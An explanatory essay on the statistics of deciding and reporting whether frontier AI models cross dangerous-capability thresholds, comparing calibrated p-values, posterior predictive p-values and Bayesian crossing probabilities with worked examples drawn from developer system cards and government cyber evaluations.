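# Calibrated p-values and posterior probabilities in deciding and reporting dangerous-capability thresholds

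## What a threshold evaluation asks, and the two ways to read its result

Companies that build large AI models test them for abilities that could help someone cause severe harm, such as breaking into computer networks or guiding a novice through producing a virus. Many of these companies have also published capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which they promise to apply stronger safeguards. Deciding whether a model has reached a threshold is partly a statistical problem, because a test consists of a limited number of attempts and the results depend partly on chance. Several probabilities can describe such a result, and they are easy to confuse. Statisticians have disagreed for more than twenty years about one of them, the posterior predictive p-value. Some want a p-value that lets them reject a true statistical model at a known rate, while others prefer one they can read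 directly as a probability about future data.

### From a threshold to a number

Carter Musheno's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a primer from the Washington think tank CSIS, counts a capability as dangerous when it weakens a real constraint on a credible path to harm. An impressive skill may not meet this definition; a model can explain uranium enrichment well, for example, without helping anyone get centrifuges.

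METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, describes how developers mostly write their thresholds in words and then compare evaluation results with them. OpenAI, for example, places a model at its Critical cybersecurity threshold if, among other things, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems with no human help. That definition contains no percentage, so before calculating any probabilities, someone has to choose a test, and a success rate on that test, to stand in for the threshold. The probabilities below are all about this stand-in. Suppose, for illustration, that a developer picks a simulated attack on a company network and treats a 50% success rate as the threshold.

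The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has built a simulation of this sort called The Last Ones. It has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, Anthropic's Mythos Preview model completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts in April 2026. A count of successes like this is the simplest result an evaluation can yield. Other evaluations yield a score averaged over many tasks, such as the same model's 73% success rate on AISI's expert-level hacking puzzles. Some evaluations have human participants. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) had 153 novices attempt laboratory work over eight weeks, 77 with the internet and AI models and 76 with the internet alone. Four of the 77 completed the core sequence of tasks,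 as did five of the 76.

### What ten attempts leave open

The threshold concerns the model's true success rate, which is the share of attempts that would succeed in an endless series under the same conditions. Nobody can observe this rate, and three successes in ten attempts do not establish that it is 30%. A model with a true rate of 45%, for example, will by chance succeed three times or fewer in about 27% of ten-attempt tests, and six times or more in about 26%.

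AISI's later results happen to include that pair of counts. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer saved version of Mythos Preview solved The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, where the earlier version had solved it in 3. The two counts alone would not have been enough to show that the newer version was stronger, but AISI had other grounds for thinking so, including its completion of a second simulation that no earlier model had completed.

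A perfect record also leaves some room for doubt. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run of Zero Energy, the hardest simulation AISI has built so far. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, puts the number of runs at 12. A model with a true success rate of 78% would go 12 for 12 about one time in twenty, so the result does not show that the model never fails. It does leave little doubt that the true rate is above 50%, because a model at exactly 50% would go 12 for 12 only once in 4,096 such tests.

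The usual textbook error bar handles such cases badly. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) point out in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that it shrinks to nothing when a model gets everything right or everything wrong, which falsely suggests certainty. In their simulations, textbook intervals that should have contained the true rate 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time, even with 100 questions.

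The phrase "under the same conditions" also covers choices about elicitation and tasks. Elicitation is the prompting, tools and training that evaluators use to get a model to show its full ability. AISI gave Mythos Preview up to 100 million tokens (small chunks of text) per attempt and expected it to do better with more. On tasks, the US standards agency NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* separates a model's accuracy on a benchmark's fixed questions from its accuracy across the wider population of similar questions. Ten attempts on one simulated network are decent evidence about that network but weaker evidence about networks in general.

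### Null hypothesis, test statistic and p-value

One way to deal with the uncertainty is to start from a claim, called the null hypothesis, and reject it if the data would be surprising enough were it true. A cautious developer might use "this model's true rate is at least 50%" as the null. This is a rule-out test, because rejecting the null clears the model. A rule-in test starts from the opposite null, that the model is below the threshold, and rejecting it triggers safeguards.

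The test statistic is the summary of the data used in the comparison, here the number of successes, 3. *The ASA's Statement on p-Values* (Wasserstein and Lazar, 2016) defines the p-value as the probability, under a specified statistical model, of getting a summary at least as extreme as the observed one.

For the rule-out test, "extreme" means few successes. The calculation assumes a success rate of exactly 50% because, of all the rates in the null hypothesis, that one is the hardest to distinguish from a rate below the threshold. Ten attempts can produce 1,024 sequences of success and failure. At a 50% success rate, all of these are equally likely, and 176 of them contain three successes or fewer, so the p-value is 176/1,024, or about 0.17. A model exactly at the threshold would do this badly about one time in six, so by the customary standard of 0.05, the result is too weak to rule out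 that the model has reached the threshold.

### What "uniform under the null" means

If a model's true rate is exactly 50%, the null of the rule-out test is only just true. If we repeated the whole evaluation on this model 1,000 times, and the p-value is uniform under the null, the 1,000 p-values would spread evenly between 0 and 1, with about 50 below 0.05, about 100 below 0.10, and about 500 below 0.5.

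Suppose the developer clears a model whenever the p-value is below 0.05. Each of those 50 or so low values is then a false clearance, meaning the developer treats a model as below the threshold when it is at or above it. The rate of false clearances is lower for models further above the threshold. This is useful for making decisions because the developer knows the rate at the threshold before running any attempts. (In a rule-in test, the corresponding mistake is a false alarm, which means treating a model as having crossed the threshold when it is below it.) A p-value with this property, whether by construction or after adjustment, is a calibrated p-value, or u-value.

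With counts, the property holds only approximately. The blog post *Distribution of p-values under the null hypothesis for discrete data* (2025) explains that p-values under the null are often uniform but not always. Ten attempts allow only eleven possible p-values. One success gives 0.011 and two give 0.055, so a p-value below 0.05 requires at most one success. At a true rate of 50%, a p-value below 0.05 occurs about 11 times in 1,000 with ten attempts and about 44 times with 100 attempts, compared with 50 if p-values were uniform. The discrepancy makes false clearances rarer, but it also makes it harder to clear a model that deserves it.

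### Prior and posterior

The other approach, Bayesian statistics, assigns probabilities to the possible values of the true rate. The evaluator starts with a prior, a distribution that describes how plausible each rate is before the test. A flat prior treats every rate from 0 to 100% as equally plausible. The evaluator then updates the prior with the test data to get a posterior, which describes how plausible each rate is after the test.

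Bowyer and colleagues give a simple formula for the posterior when attempts are independent and each one succeeds or fails. With a flat prior and s successes in n attempts, the posterior is a Beta(1 + s, 1 + n − s) distribution, which belongs to a standard family of curves over the range from 0 to 1. Three successes in ten give Beta(4, 8). Its middle 95% runs from about 11% to 61%, and the threshold is well inside that range. Thirty successes in a hundred would narrow the range to roughly 22% to 40%.

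The crossing probability is the posterior probability that the model's true success rate is at or above the 50% threshold. With a flat prior, 3 successes in 10 attempts give a crossing probability of about 0.11. The result depends on the prior. An evaluator who added the equivalent of one success and seven failures to the flat prior would get about 0.01 from the same ten attempts.

### Three probabilities from one result

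The 50% success rate in the rule-out test came from the threshold. Often, an evaluator wants to check the statistical model itself, such as the assumption that all ten attempts had the same chance of success. No hypothesis then specifies the rate, so the evaluator has to estimate it from the data. A common check is to fit the model and imagine running the same evaluation again under the fitted model, which gives replicated data. The posterior predictive p-value is the posterior probability that replicated data are at least as extreme as the observed data.

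Given 3 successes in 10 attempts and the flat prior, the probability that ten new attempts would produce three or fewer successes is about 0.56. The table lists this with the other two figures and shows what all three would be for a much stronger AI model with 8 successes in 10. "Extreme" means "few successes" throughout.

| Number | What it is the probability of | 3 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
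| Calibrated p-value (approximately, with counts) | A result this low or lower, if the true rate were exactly 50% | 0.17 | 0.99 |
| Posterior predictive p-value | A result this low or lower, if the evaluation ran again under the fitted model | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| Crossing probability | A true rate of 50% or more, given the data and the prior | 0.11 | 0.97 |

The posterior predictive p-value is nearly the same for the weak result and the strong one. Its calculation doesn't use the 50% line, and the fitted model's rate is estimated from the observed count, so the model readily produces similar counts. Someone checking the assumption of equal chances would use a different test statistic, such as the longest run of failures. But even a well-chosen posterior predictive p-value measures how well a statistical model fits the data, not the probability that an AI model is dangerous. The two are easy to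 confuse because the p-value is also a posterior probability.

Statisticians disagree about whether this number is flawed. Its values are generally not uniform when the statistical model is true, and they tend to bunch around 0.5. Hjort, Dahl and Steinbakk (2005), in *Post-Processing Posterior Predictive P-values*, argue that this makes the values difficult to interpret and compare. Andrew Gelman does not consider it a defect. In *Two simple examples for understanding posterior p-values* (2013), he writes that a value of 0.4 means that anyone who believes the model should expect a 40% chance that tomorrow's test statistic will exceed today's. In the blog post *Understanding posterior p-values*, David Kaplan said that he understood this explanation but could not tell whether 0.4 meant a good fit or a bad one. Gelman replied that fit depends on the question being asked.

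A direct reading and a known error rate are both reasonable to want, but Gelman (2007), in *Bayesian Checking of the Second Levels of Hierarchical Models*, writes that "in general, you cannot have both". Gelman (2014), in *Discussion with Sander Greenland on posterior predictive checks*, traces the disagreement to whether the aim is to reject a model with a specified probability or to explore where it misfits.

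Many readers of an evaluation report want a crossing probability rather than either of these. When OpenAI wrote of its Astra model that "we cannot rule out Critical capability level at this time", the obvious next question was how likely it was that the model had reached that level, and only a crossing probability answers it. If the report gives a p-value, many people will read it as a crossing probability anyway. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a systematic review of 55 studies, found misreadings widespread even among people with advanced statistical training. A common one was the inverse probability fallacy, which mistakes the p-value for the probability that the null is true. Wasserstein and Lazar warn against the same error.

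This mistake is easy to make partly because the two numbers can be close. With 42 successes in 100 attempts, the rule-out p-value is 0.067 and the crossing probability under a flat prior is 0.055. Greenland and Poole, whom Gelman quotes in *p values and statistical practice 2* (2015), note that one-sided p-values approximate such posterior probabilities when the prior is weak. Gelman writes that he once thought the same way but has come to distrust it. The agreement depends on a weak prior, which an evaluator with relevant earlier results does not have.

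A developer can use whatever number it calculates from an evaluation in two ways. It can use the number in a gate, a rule fixed in advance for when a result triggers or releases safeguards. The rates of false clearance and false alarm matter a great deal in a gate. The developer can also publish the number for people who did not run the test and want to know how worried to be. Which number should it use for each purpose?

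## How developers decide and report today

At Anthropic, a company official judges whether a model has crossed a capability threshold by weighing test scores together with expert opinions and the experience of staff. The company publishes a long report called a system card with each major model. Its 2026 cards contain many test scores, often next to a cutoff that Anthropic set for that test, but a score above the cutoff does not by itself trigger safeguards.

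### The retreat from rule-in and rule-out tests

Anthropic sets out its promises about dangerous capabilities in its Responsible Scaling Policy. Before version 3.0, adopted in February 2026, the policy required the company to determine whether each model needed a particular level of safeguards, so the company tended to present evaluations as ruling a threshold in or out. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, published that April, the company must still address whether a model has crossed each threshold, but it now puts more weight on an overall assessment of risk and less on the terms "rule-in" and "rule-out".

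Anthropic used those terms more loosely than a statistician would. Its rule-out evaluations were tasks that a dangerous model could presumably do, so a model's failure counted as evidence that it was not dangerous. A statistical rule-out test follows the same logic but also includes the probability that a dangerous model would fail by chance. Anthropic's table lists a pass mark for each task but not this probability.

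The approach also stops working once models pass the tests. On a task to speed up a piece of code, Anthropic treated a 300-fold speedup as equivalent to 40 hours of work, and Mythos Preview achieved 399-fold. It also passed the 40-hour line in forecasting, but not in writing a compiler, where it scored 77.2% and needed 90%. Anthropic concluded that the suite "no longer provides evidence that capabilities are short of the thresholds". By September, Anthropic had stopped running these tasks on its newest model.

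When a model passes a rule-out test, the null hypothesis is not rejected, but it is not shown to be true either. A model may do very well on short tasks with checkable answers and still be a poor researcher, which is roughly what Anthropic believes about its own models. *Claude Opus 4.6*, a review of the system card for an earlier model, objects that a developer whose model passes every test for a property should either presume that the model has the property or admit that it needed better tests. Anthropic more or less admits that it needed better tests.

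OpenAI said it could not rule out the Critical level for its Astra model. This statement also has the form of a test result that fails to reject the null hypothesis that the model has reached that level.

### Lines that trigger nothing

Anthropic has two thresholds for biological and chemical weapons. A model reaches the known-weapons threshold (CB-1 in the cards) if it can significantly help people with basic technical training to make or obtain existing kinds of weapon that could do catastrophic damage. The novel-weapons threshold (CB-2) covers new kinds of weapon.

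For most of its biology tests, Anthropic sets a "benchmark of notable capability", a result it would consider worth attention. The table compares the April results with those in Anthropic's September card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with and without certain safeguards.

| Test | Line | Mythos Preview (April) | Mythos 5.1 (September) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two long virology planning tasks | Above 0.80 | 0.81 and 0.94 | 0.81 and 0.87 |
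| Virology questions with images | 0.221, the experts' average | 0.574 | 0.58, on a revised version |
| DNA designs that get past screening | Success for all 10 pathogens | Below the line | 1 of 10 |
| Prediction of how RNA sequences function | 75th percentile of 57 human participants | Above the line | Above the line |
| Expert ratings of help with novel weapons | Top rating from a third of experts, and at least three | No top ratings | No top ratings; rule not restated |

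Mythos Preview scored above the line on both virology tasks and more than doubled the experts' average on the questions with images. Even so, Anthropic wrote that for the known-weapons threshold it was "hard to be confident regarding whether a model passes", but it applied strong safeguards anyway. In September it wrote that it had "conservatively treated" earlier models as having the capability, and it treated Mythos 5.1 the same way.

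This is reasonable under uncertainty if a false clearance would be much worse than a false alarm. But it means that the safeguards did not depend on the figure of 0.81, since they would also have stayed in place at 0.79.

Mythos 5.1 passed the first line for RNA sequences and another for predicting whether modified virus shells would assemble. Anthropic still determined that the model was below the novel-weapons threshold, because the people who worked with it found that it rarely had original ideas, showed poor strategic judgement and made mistakes that only an expert would catch. Anthropic considers automated tests necessary for this decision but not sufficient.

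### A margin of 0.01

On the first virology task, the older Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.79 and Mythos Preview scored 0.81, which puts them on opposite sides of the threshold. Whether this difference is meaningful depends on how much the score varies from run to run. Anthropic gives these scores without an interval in the text of both cards.

Suppose that each score is the average of ten runs, and that individual runs vary with a standard deviation of 0.10. The average then has a standard error of about 0.03, three times the distance between 0.81 and the 0.80 threshold. With a weak prior, a score of 0.81 would give a crossing probability of about 62%, and a score of 0.79 would give about 38%. Neither a rule-in test nor a rule-out test would reject its null hypothesis for either model. Distinguishing 0.81 from 0.80 at the 0.05 level would take about 270 runs. Under the same assumptions, Mythos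 5.1's score of 0.87 on the second task would give a crossing probability of about 99%.

(The April scores are also the highest that Anthropic saw across several saved versions of the model, which complicates any such calculation.)

Small changes to a test can shift scores as much as chance can. When Anthropic updated the software for its virology questions with images before the September card, Claude Opus 5's score fell from 0.59 to 0.55 and Mythos 5's rose from 0.56 to 0.59, reversing their order. Anthropic does not regard these differences as meaningful, and it is probably right, but they are three or four times as large as the margin by which two of its models passed the 0.80 line on the other test.

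GPT-6.2 Astra, by contrast, succeeded in all 12 runs of AISI's Zero Energy simulation. If its true success rate were at a 50% threshold, the chance of such a record would be 1 in 4,096, which is the p-value for a rule-in test. The crossing probability is 0.9999 under a flat prior and about 0.91 under the sceptical prior that cut the crossing probability for 3 successes in 10 to about 0.01. Anyone using any of these numbers would treat the model as having crossed the threshold, so the choice of statistic would not change the decision. It would be more useful to ask how well one simulated network represents real ones.

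### The intervals Anthropic does report

Anthropic's September card gives 95% bootstrap intervals for the virology questions with images and the DNA screening test. A bootstrap recalculates an average on many random resamples of the data. The virology interval hardly helps show whether the score crossed the threshold, because 0.58 is far above 0.221. The card gives no interval for the score of 0.81 against a threshold of 0.80, where one was most needed.

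Anthropic also reports 95% intervals for its capability index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one figure for each model. Mythos 5.1 has an index of 161.98 (158.20 to 169.00), and Mythos 5 has 159.46 (156.30 to 165.46). The intervals overlap considerably, and Anthropic sensibly describes the two models as comparable.

These intervals are easy to mistake for ordinary 95% intervals, but they are probably narrower. Anthropic recalculates the index 100 times, each time with a random 80% of the benchmarks, and takes the middle 95% of the results. This shows how much the index depends on which benchmarks go into it. For a simple average, random 80% subsets vary only half as much as fresh samples of the full size would. The index is more complicated than an average, but the same problem should apply to some degree.

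Anthropic has not defined a threshold on this scale. It uses the index to see whether progress is speeding up, which is relevant to its threshold for automated AI research.

### Experts as the measuring instrument

As models pass the automated tests, developers have to rely more on human opinion to decide. In April, Anthropic had more than a dozen experts try to plan a catastrophic attack with Mythos Preview's help and then rate that help from 0 to 4. A rating of 4 meant rare insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert. Anthropic said it would take the results as a meaningful signal of plausible novel-weapons capability if at least a third of the experts, and no fewer than three, gave a 4. This numerical rule for a defined group of people is about as close as the card comes to a gate, although meeting it would have produced a "signal" and not an automatic decision.

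Anthropic didn't work out error rates for the rule, but they can be estimated. With a panel of 12 independent experts, the rule requires four top ratings. If exactly a third of all suitable experts would give the model the top rating of 4, the panel would produce fewer than four such ratings, and so wrongly clear the model, about 39% of the time. If half of them would, the panel would wrongly clear it about 7% of the time. Both rates are high for a rule about catastrophic weapons.

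The result was much clearer than the rule, because none of the experts gave a 4 and the median rating was 2. If a third of suitable experts would give a 4, the chance that none of 12 would is under 1%, and the crossing probability with a flat prior is even lower. Anthropic could have reported either number in one sentence.

Both calculations assume that the experts judge independently, which is doubtful. They all followed the same structured exercise, and if it brought out the model's abilities poorly, every rating would be too low. The panels can also be tiny. In September, two chemistry experts rated Mythos 5.1 as comparable to a knowledgeable expert, and a third gave it a 0. One or two more ratings could easily have changed the balance of opinion.

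### Automated research and a doubling that didn't count

A model reaches Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI has dramatically accelerated AI progress. Anthropic judges the second condition by whether the pace of progress has doubled.

In April, the capability index was rising 1.86 to 4.3 times as fast as before, depending on where Anthropic split the trend. Most of that range is above 2, but Anthropic judged that Mythos Preview had not crossed the threshold, because only acceleration caused by AI counts. It had interviewed the people behind the recent advances and concluded that the advances came from human research. It called this its most direct evidence but also the evidence it was "least able to substantiate publicly". Staff reported that the model made them about four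 times as productive, and Anthropic estimated that this less than doubled overall progress.

These arguments may well be correct. The index can't separate AI's contribution from the effects of more staff or computing power, so a rule that triggered on the index alone would raise false alarms. But the decision now rests on interviews and an estimate of how productivity turns into progress, and nobody outside the company can calculate an error rate for either. Anthropic acknowledged that it was less confident in this conclusion than it had been for any earlier model.

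Anthropic also surveyed 18 people about Mythos Preview. One thought it could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer. Four gave it a 50% chance of being able to do so after three more months of work on the software around it. Those four answers are the closest this part of the card comes to a probability of crossing the threshold, but they are opinions about a junior job, which is a lower bar than the threshold. After the previous release, the numbers fell when Anthropic discussed the answers with respondents. It suspected the same would happen this time but didn't hold those discussions.

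All 18 people were judging the same model, so they disagree about a single fact and some of them are wrong. The count of 1 in 18 is therefore not a success rate. A majority answering "no" would be weak reassurance, because if even a quarter of the people who use a model every day thought it could do a colleague's job, that would be good evidence that the threshold was near. Anthropic did not specify a survey result that would have changed its conclusion.

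The main reason Anthropic gave for its decision was that its staff had used Mythos Preview extensively and the model did not seem close to replacing them. The company calls this a qualitative judgement by its Responsible Scaling Officer, who makes the final determination, and concedes that it is "inherently difficult to make its basis legible".

### The autumn models

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026) bases its biology decision largely on a comparison with an earlier model, Mythos 5.1. Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and shared several of the weaknesses that had kept that model below the novel-weapons threshold, so Anthropic placed it below the threshold too. This is a sensible use of earlier evidence, similar to how a Bayesian would use a prior. But if each model is only a little better than the last, an error in the first decision could carry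 over to all the later ones.

Outside testing doesn't supply the missing decision rule. METR (2026) had ten business days to test Opus 5.5 on five tasks, focusing on whether the model would dramatically accelerate AI research at Anthropic. METR said it did not intend the work to verify compliance with any specific threshold in Anthropic's policies.

Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, again one model with different safeguards, came out in November. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary on the system card, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes results from an exercise in which teams wrote research plans with the model's help. Graders estimated that reproducing the plans without it would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5, but no plan had yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic that the model is below the novel-weapons threshold but asks, fairly, "what kind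 of higher number would have triggered" it. It is unclear, for example, whether 30 days or a feasibility score of 5 would have been enough.

Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic made the wrong decision on automated research. Shortly before, METR had estimated that AI was speeding up AI research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and potentially by as much as 3. The central estimate is just below Anthropic's yardstick of 2. Suppose, for illustration, that METR's uncertainty followed a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, with a median of 1.9 and a 5% chance of exceeding 3. The probability that the true factor was above 2 would then be about 43%, and a report that said only that the estimate was below 2 would leave out that risk. METR and Anthropic may also be measuring somewhat different things, since Anthropic looks for a sustained doubling in the pace of progress that it can attribute to AI.

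### Safeguards without a crossed threshold

Developers can also change their thresholds. In April, the novel-weapons threshold covered any model that could "significantly help" a capable team, and Anthropic admitted that on a very literal reading many models already did. By September, the model had to be able to substitute for the scarce experts such a team would otherwise need to recruit. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists updates to both this threshold and the one for automated research. The new wording is clearer, but an error rate applies to a particular hypothesis, so a developer that used formal tests would have to redo its calculations after each revision.

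Anthropic also strengthens safeguards without deciding that a model has crossed a threshold. It placed Mythos 5.1 below the novel-weapons threshold but still restricted access to some of its biology abilities. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels*, a blog post about the earlier Mythos 5 and Fable 5, notes the same pattern and proposes that developers add formal warning levels between the existing thresholds. In April, Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from general release because of its hacking skills, and said the decision did not stem from its scaling policy's requirements.

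Adding safeguards early reduces the harm from wrongly clearing a model, because a model that has crossed the threshold may have strong safeguards anyway. It also makes the threshold decision less important to the company. Anthropic says it may analyse in less detail whether a model has crossed a threshold if the necessary safeguards are already in place. Outsiders then get less information about how dangerous the model is, even if the safeguards are adequate.

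In the chapters where Anthropic makes these decisions, it relies on point scores and judgement, and occasionally gives an interval. It gives no p-value, crossing probability or error rate for any of the thresholds. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview scored 0.81, but not how often its decision process would clear a model that it shouldn't, or how likely it thinks it is that this happened.

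## Stating the threshold as a hypothesis and computing the result

Most thresholds are written in words, so a statistical test needs a proxy task. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) gives the example of testing whether a model helps someone pass a multiple-choice exam on synthesising a pathogen, since evaluators can't watch an amateur build a bioweapon with the model's help.

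Suppose a developer has chosen a proxy task and a threshold of a 10% success rate. It runs 50 independent attempts, and the model succeeds twice. The observed rate of 4% is less than half the threshold, but whether the developer can conclude that the model is below the threshold depends on which claim it set out to reject.

### Rule-out and rule-in tests on the same data

In a rule-out test, the null hypothesis is that the true rate is 10% or more. The p-value is the chance of two successes or fewer at a rate of exactly 10%, which is the sum of three terms:

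- No successes: 0.9^50, or about 0.005.
- One success, which could come on any of the 50 attempts: 50 × 0.1 × 0.9^49, or about 0.029.
- Two successes, which could come on any of 1,225 pairs of attempts: 1,225 × 0.1² × 0.9^48, or about 0.078.

The p-value is 0.112, so the developer can't clear the model at the 5% level. With one success, the p-value would have been 0.034, and the model would have passed.

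In a rule-in test, the null hypothesis is that the true rate is below 10%, and the p-value is the chance of two or more successes if the rate is 10%. That chance is 0.966, so the developer has no reason to reject the null and the test does not trigger safeguards. Triggering them would take 10 successes in 50, an observed rate of 20%.

With 2 to 9 successes, neither test rejects its null hypothesis, so the safeguards stay on if the developer chose a rule-out test and off if it chose a rule-in test. The table shows how often each test rejects its null at the 5% level for models with different true success rates.

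| True success rate | Rule-out test clears, 10 attempts | Rule-out test clears, 50 attempts | Rule-in test triggers, 10 attempts | Rule-in test triggers, 50 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | Never | 74% | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% |
| 5% | Never | 28% | 0.1% | Under 0.1% |
| 10% (the threshold) | Never | 3.4% | 1.3% | 2.5% |
| 20% | Never | Under 0.1% | 12% | 56% |
| 30% | Never | Under 0.1% | 35% | 96% |

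With ten attempts, the rule-out test can't clear any model, because even ten straight failures give a p-value of 0.35. The rule-in test needs four successes in ten, which a model at twice the threshold achieves only 12% of the time. The other 88% of the time, the test doesn't trigger safeguards. A small number of attempts therefore favours safeguards under a rule-out test and clearance under a rule-in test.

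Under a rule-in test, a developer that would rather avoid safeguards does best by testing as little as possible, whereas a rule-out test requires it to run enough attempts to show that its model is below the threshold. I think this is a strong reason to prefer rule-out tests when the developer runs its own evaluations.

A rule-out test holds back many harmless models. With 50 attempts, a model with a true rate of 5%, half the threshold, fails to get clearance 72% of the time. How much that matters depends on how much worse a false clearance is than a false alarm. But the developer can reduce this error by running more attempts, and it has a strong incentive to do so.

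Developers often argue that a model is safe because it is not capable enough to do serious harm. UK AISI considers this a good argument for weak models, but thinks confidence in it should decrease as evaluation results approach the threshold. The rule-out p-value reflects this decrease in confidence, rising from 0.005 with no successes to 0.034 with one, 0.112 with two, 0.25 with three and 0.43 with four. Reporting only that the model scored "below the threshold" hides these differences.

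### The same result as a crossing probability

With a flat prior, 2 successes and 48 failures give a Beta(3, 49) posterior. The crossing probability is the area under this curve above 10%. When a and b are whole numbers, the area under a Beta(a, b) curve above a given rate equals the chance of at most a − 1 successes in a + b − 1 attempts with that success rate. Here that is the chance of at most 2 successes in 51 attempts with a 10% success rate, which is 0.104.

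An evaluator with relevant experience wouldn't use a flat prior. Suppose one evaluator expects the model to be weak and uses a Beta(1, 19) prior, which has a mean of 5%. The posterior is Beta(3, 67), and the probability that the success rate exceeds the 10% threshold is 0.026, which equals the chance of at most 2 successes in 69 attempts at a 10% success rate. Another evaluator expects a stronger model and uses Beta(2, 8), which has a mean of 20%. The posterior is then Beta(4, 56), and the probability of exceeding the threshold is 0.146, the chance of at most 3 successes in 59 attempts at the same rate.

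| Prior | Average rate under the prior | Crossing probability before the test | Crossing probability after 2 successes in 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat, Beta(1, 1) | 50% | 0.90 | 0.104 |
| Beta(1, 19) | 5% | 0.14 | 0.026 |
| Beta(2, 8) | 20% | 0.77 | 0.146 |

If the developer's gate clears any model with a crossing probability below 5%, the evaluator with the Beta(1, 19) prior clears this model and the other two do not, even though all three saw the same 50 attempts.

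It also isn't obvious which prior is the cautious one. Beta(2, 8) is the flat prior plus one success and seven failures. When the threshold was 50% and the model had succeeded 3 times in 10, this prior cut the crossing probability from 0.11 to about 0.01. With a threshold of 10%, it raises the crossing probability because its mean of 20% is above the threshold.

Using Beta(1, 19) as the prior is equivalent to adding 18 failures to a flat prior, so a developer would need to justify those failures. If the developer had seen them from this model on this task, they would be more data. Failures from last year's model are weaker evidence, since new models are usually more capable than old ones. Counting them at full weight would assume there had been no progress, which is part of what the evaluation is supposed to test.

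More attempts make the choice of prior less important. With 20 successes in 500 attempts, the observed rate is still 4%, but all three priors give crossing probabilities below 0.0001. Priors matter most when the evaluation is small and the result is near the threshold, which is also when people are most likely to argue about the decision.

### Why the p-value and the flat-prior answer nearly agree

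The rule-out p-value of 0.112 is the chance of at most 2 successes in 50 attempts, and the flat-prior crossing probability of 0.104 is the chance of at most 2 successes in 51. They differ by only one attempt, so the results are close unless the test is very small.

For a score averaged over many runs, the p-value and the crossing probability can be exactly equal. *The roles, challenges, and merits of the p value* gives a short derivation for the case where individual results follow a bell curve with a known spread. Write m for the observed average, t for the threshold and s for the standard error of the average. The p-value is the chance of getting an average of m or less from a bell curve centred on t. The crossing probability is the chance that the true value is t or more. Under a flat prior, the posterior for the true value is a bell curve centred on m. Both curves have the same width,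 and each probability is the area beyond a distance of t − m from the centre, so both equal Φ((m − t)/s), where Φ is the area under the standard bell curve to the left of a point.

*Reconciling Bayesian and Frequentist Evidence in the One-Sided Testing Problem* (Casella and Berger, 1987) proves a more general result for priors that are symmetric around the threshold and never rise as one moves away from it. When the errors are bell-shaped and the data point against the null hypothesis, the lowest posterior probability that any of these priors can give the null equals the p-value. The posterior approaches this minimum as the prior gets wider. Anyone with a narrower prior of this kind should therefore give the null a probability higher than the p-value.

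Their priors give the null and the alternative equal weight, which they call impartial. A flat prior on a success rate is not impartial in this sense when the threshold is 10%. Nine-tenths of the possible rates are above the threshold, so before the first attempt the evaluator is already 90% sure that the model has crossed it. A prior of roughly Beta(1, 6.6) splits the weight evenly, and with 2 successes in 50 it gives a probability of about 0.07 that the model has crossed. The flat prior looks neutral but is fairly pessimistic about this model, so a developer using it for a low threshold is being more careful than it may realise.

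Stephens (2023), in *The Bayesian lens and Bayesian blinkers*, suggests a more forgiving view of people who read a one-sided p-value as a posterior probability. On this view, they are in effect assuming a diffuse prior (one that is spread out, with no strong preference near the result).

### A null hypothesis of no effect at all

Stephens adds that people usually test a hypothesis because they think that it, or something close to it, might be true. A trial of whether an AI model helps novices in a laboratory might test the null hypothesis that it makes no difference. This is a point null because it specifies a single value, zero, instead of a range. A Bayesian who thinks the null might be true has to give that single value some probability, which puts a spike in the prior, and p-values and posteriors then no longer agree.

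James Berger and Thomas Sellke (1987) showed how far a p-value can be from the posterior probability of a point null. They gave the null a prior probability of 0.5 and spread the rest over a normal distribution of possible effects with the same standard deviation as a single observation. With 50 observations, a result just significant at the 5% level leaves the null with a posterior probability of 0.52, so data that a conventional test would count against the null slightly favour it. With 1,000 observations, the posterior probability is 0.82. By their formula, it passes 0.95 at around 17,000 observations, with the p-value still at 0.05.

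Statisticians call this the Jeffreys–Lindley paradox. As the number of observations grows, the effect needed for a p-value of 0.05 shrinks, and in a huge trial it might be a fraction of a percentage point. If there is no effect, the result should be near zero. The hypothesis that there is some effect, which could be large, spreads its probability over a wide range of results and gives little to one this small. A tiny difference therefore fits "no effect" better, even though it is a little further from zero than chance alone would usually put it.

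*History and nature of the Jeffreys–Lindley paradox* (Wagenmakers and Ly, 2022) traces the result to Harold Jeffreys's work in the 1930s. One of Jeffreys's first examples compared two proportions, as a trial with and without AI help does. Suppose that about half the people in each group succeed and that the odds between "same rate" and "different rates" start out even. By Jeffreys's figures, with 100 people in each group, a difference with a p-value of about 0.06 leaves the odds even. With 10,000 in each group, the data favour "same rate" unless the p-value is below about 0.005. The paradox is therefore mild at the size of most trials with human participants.

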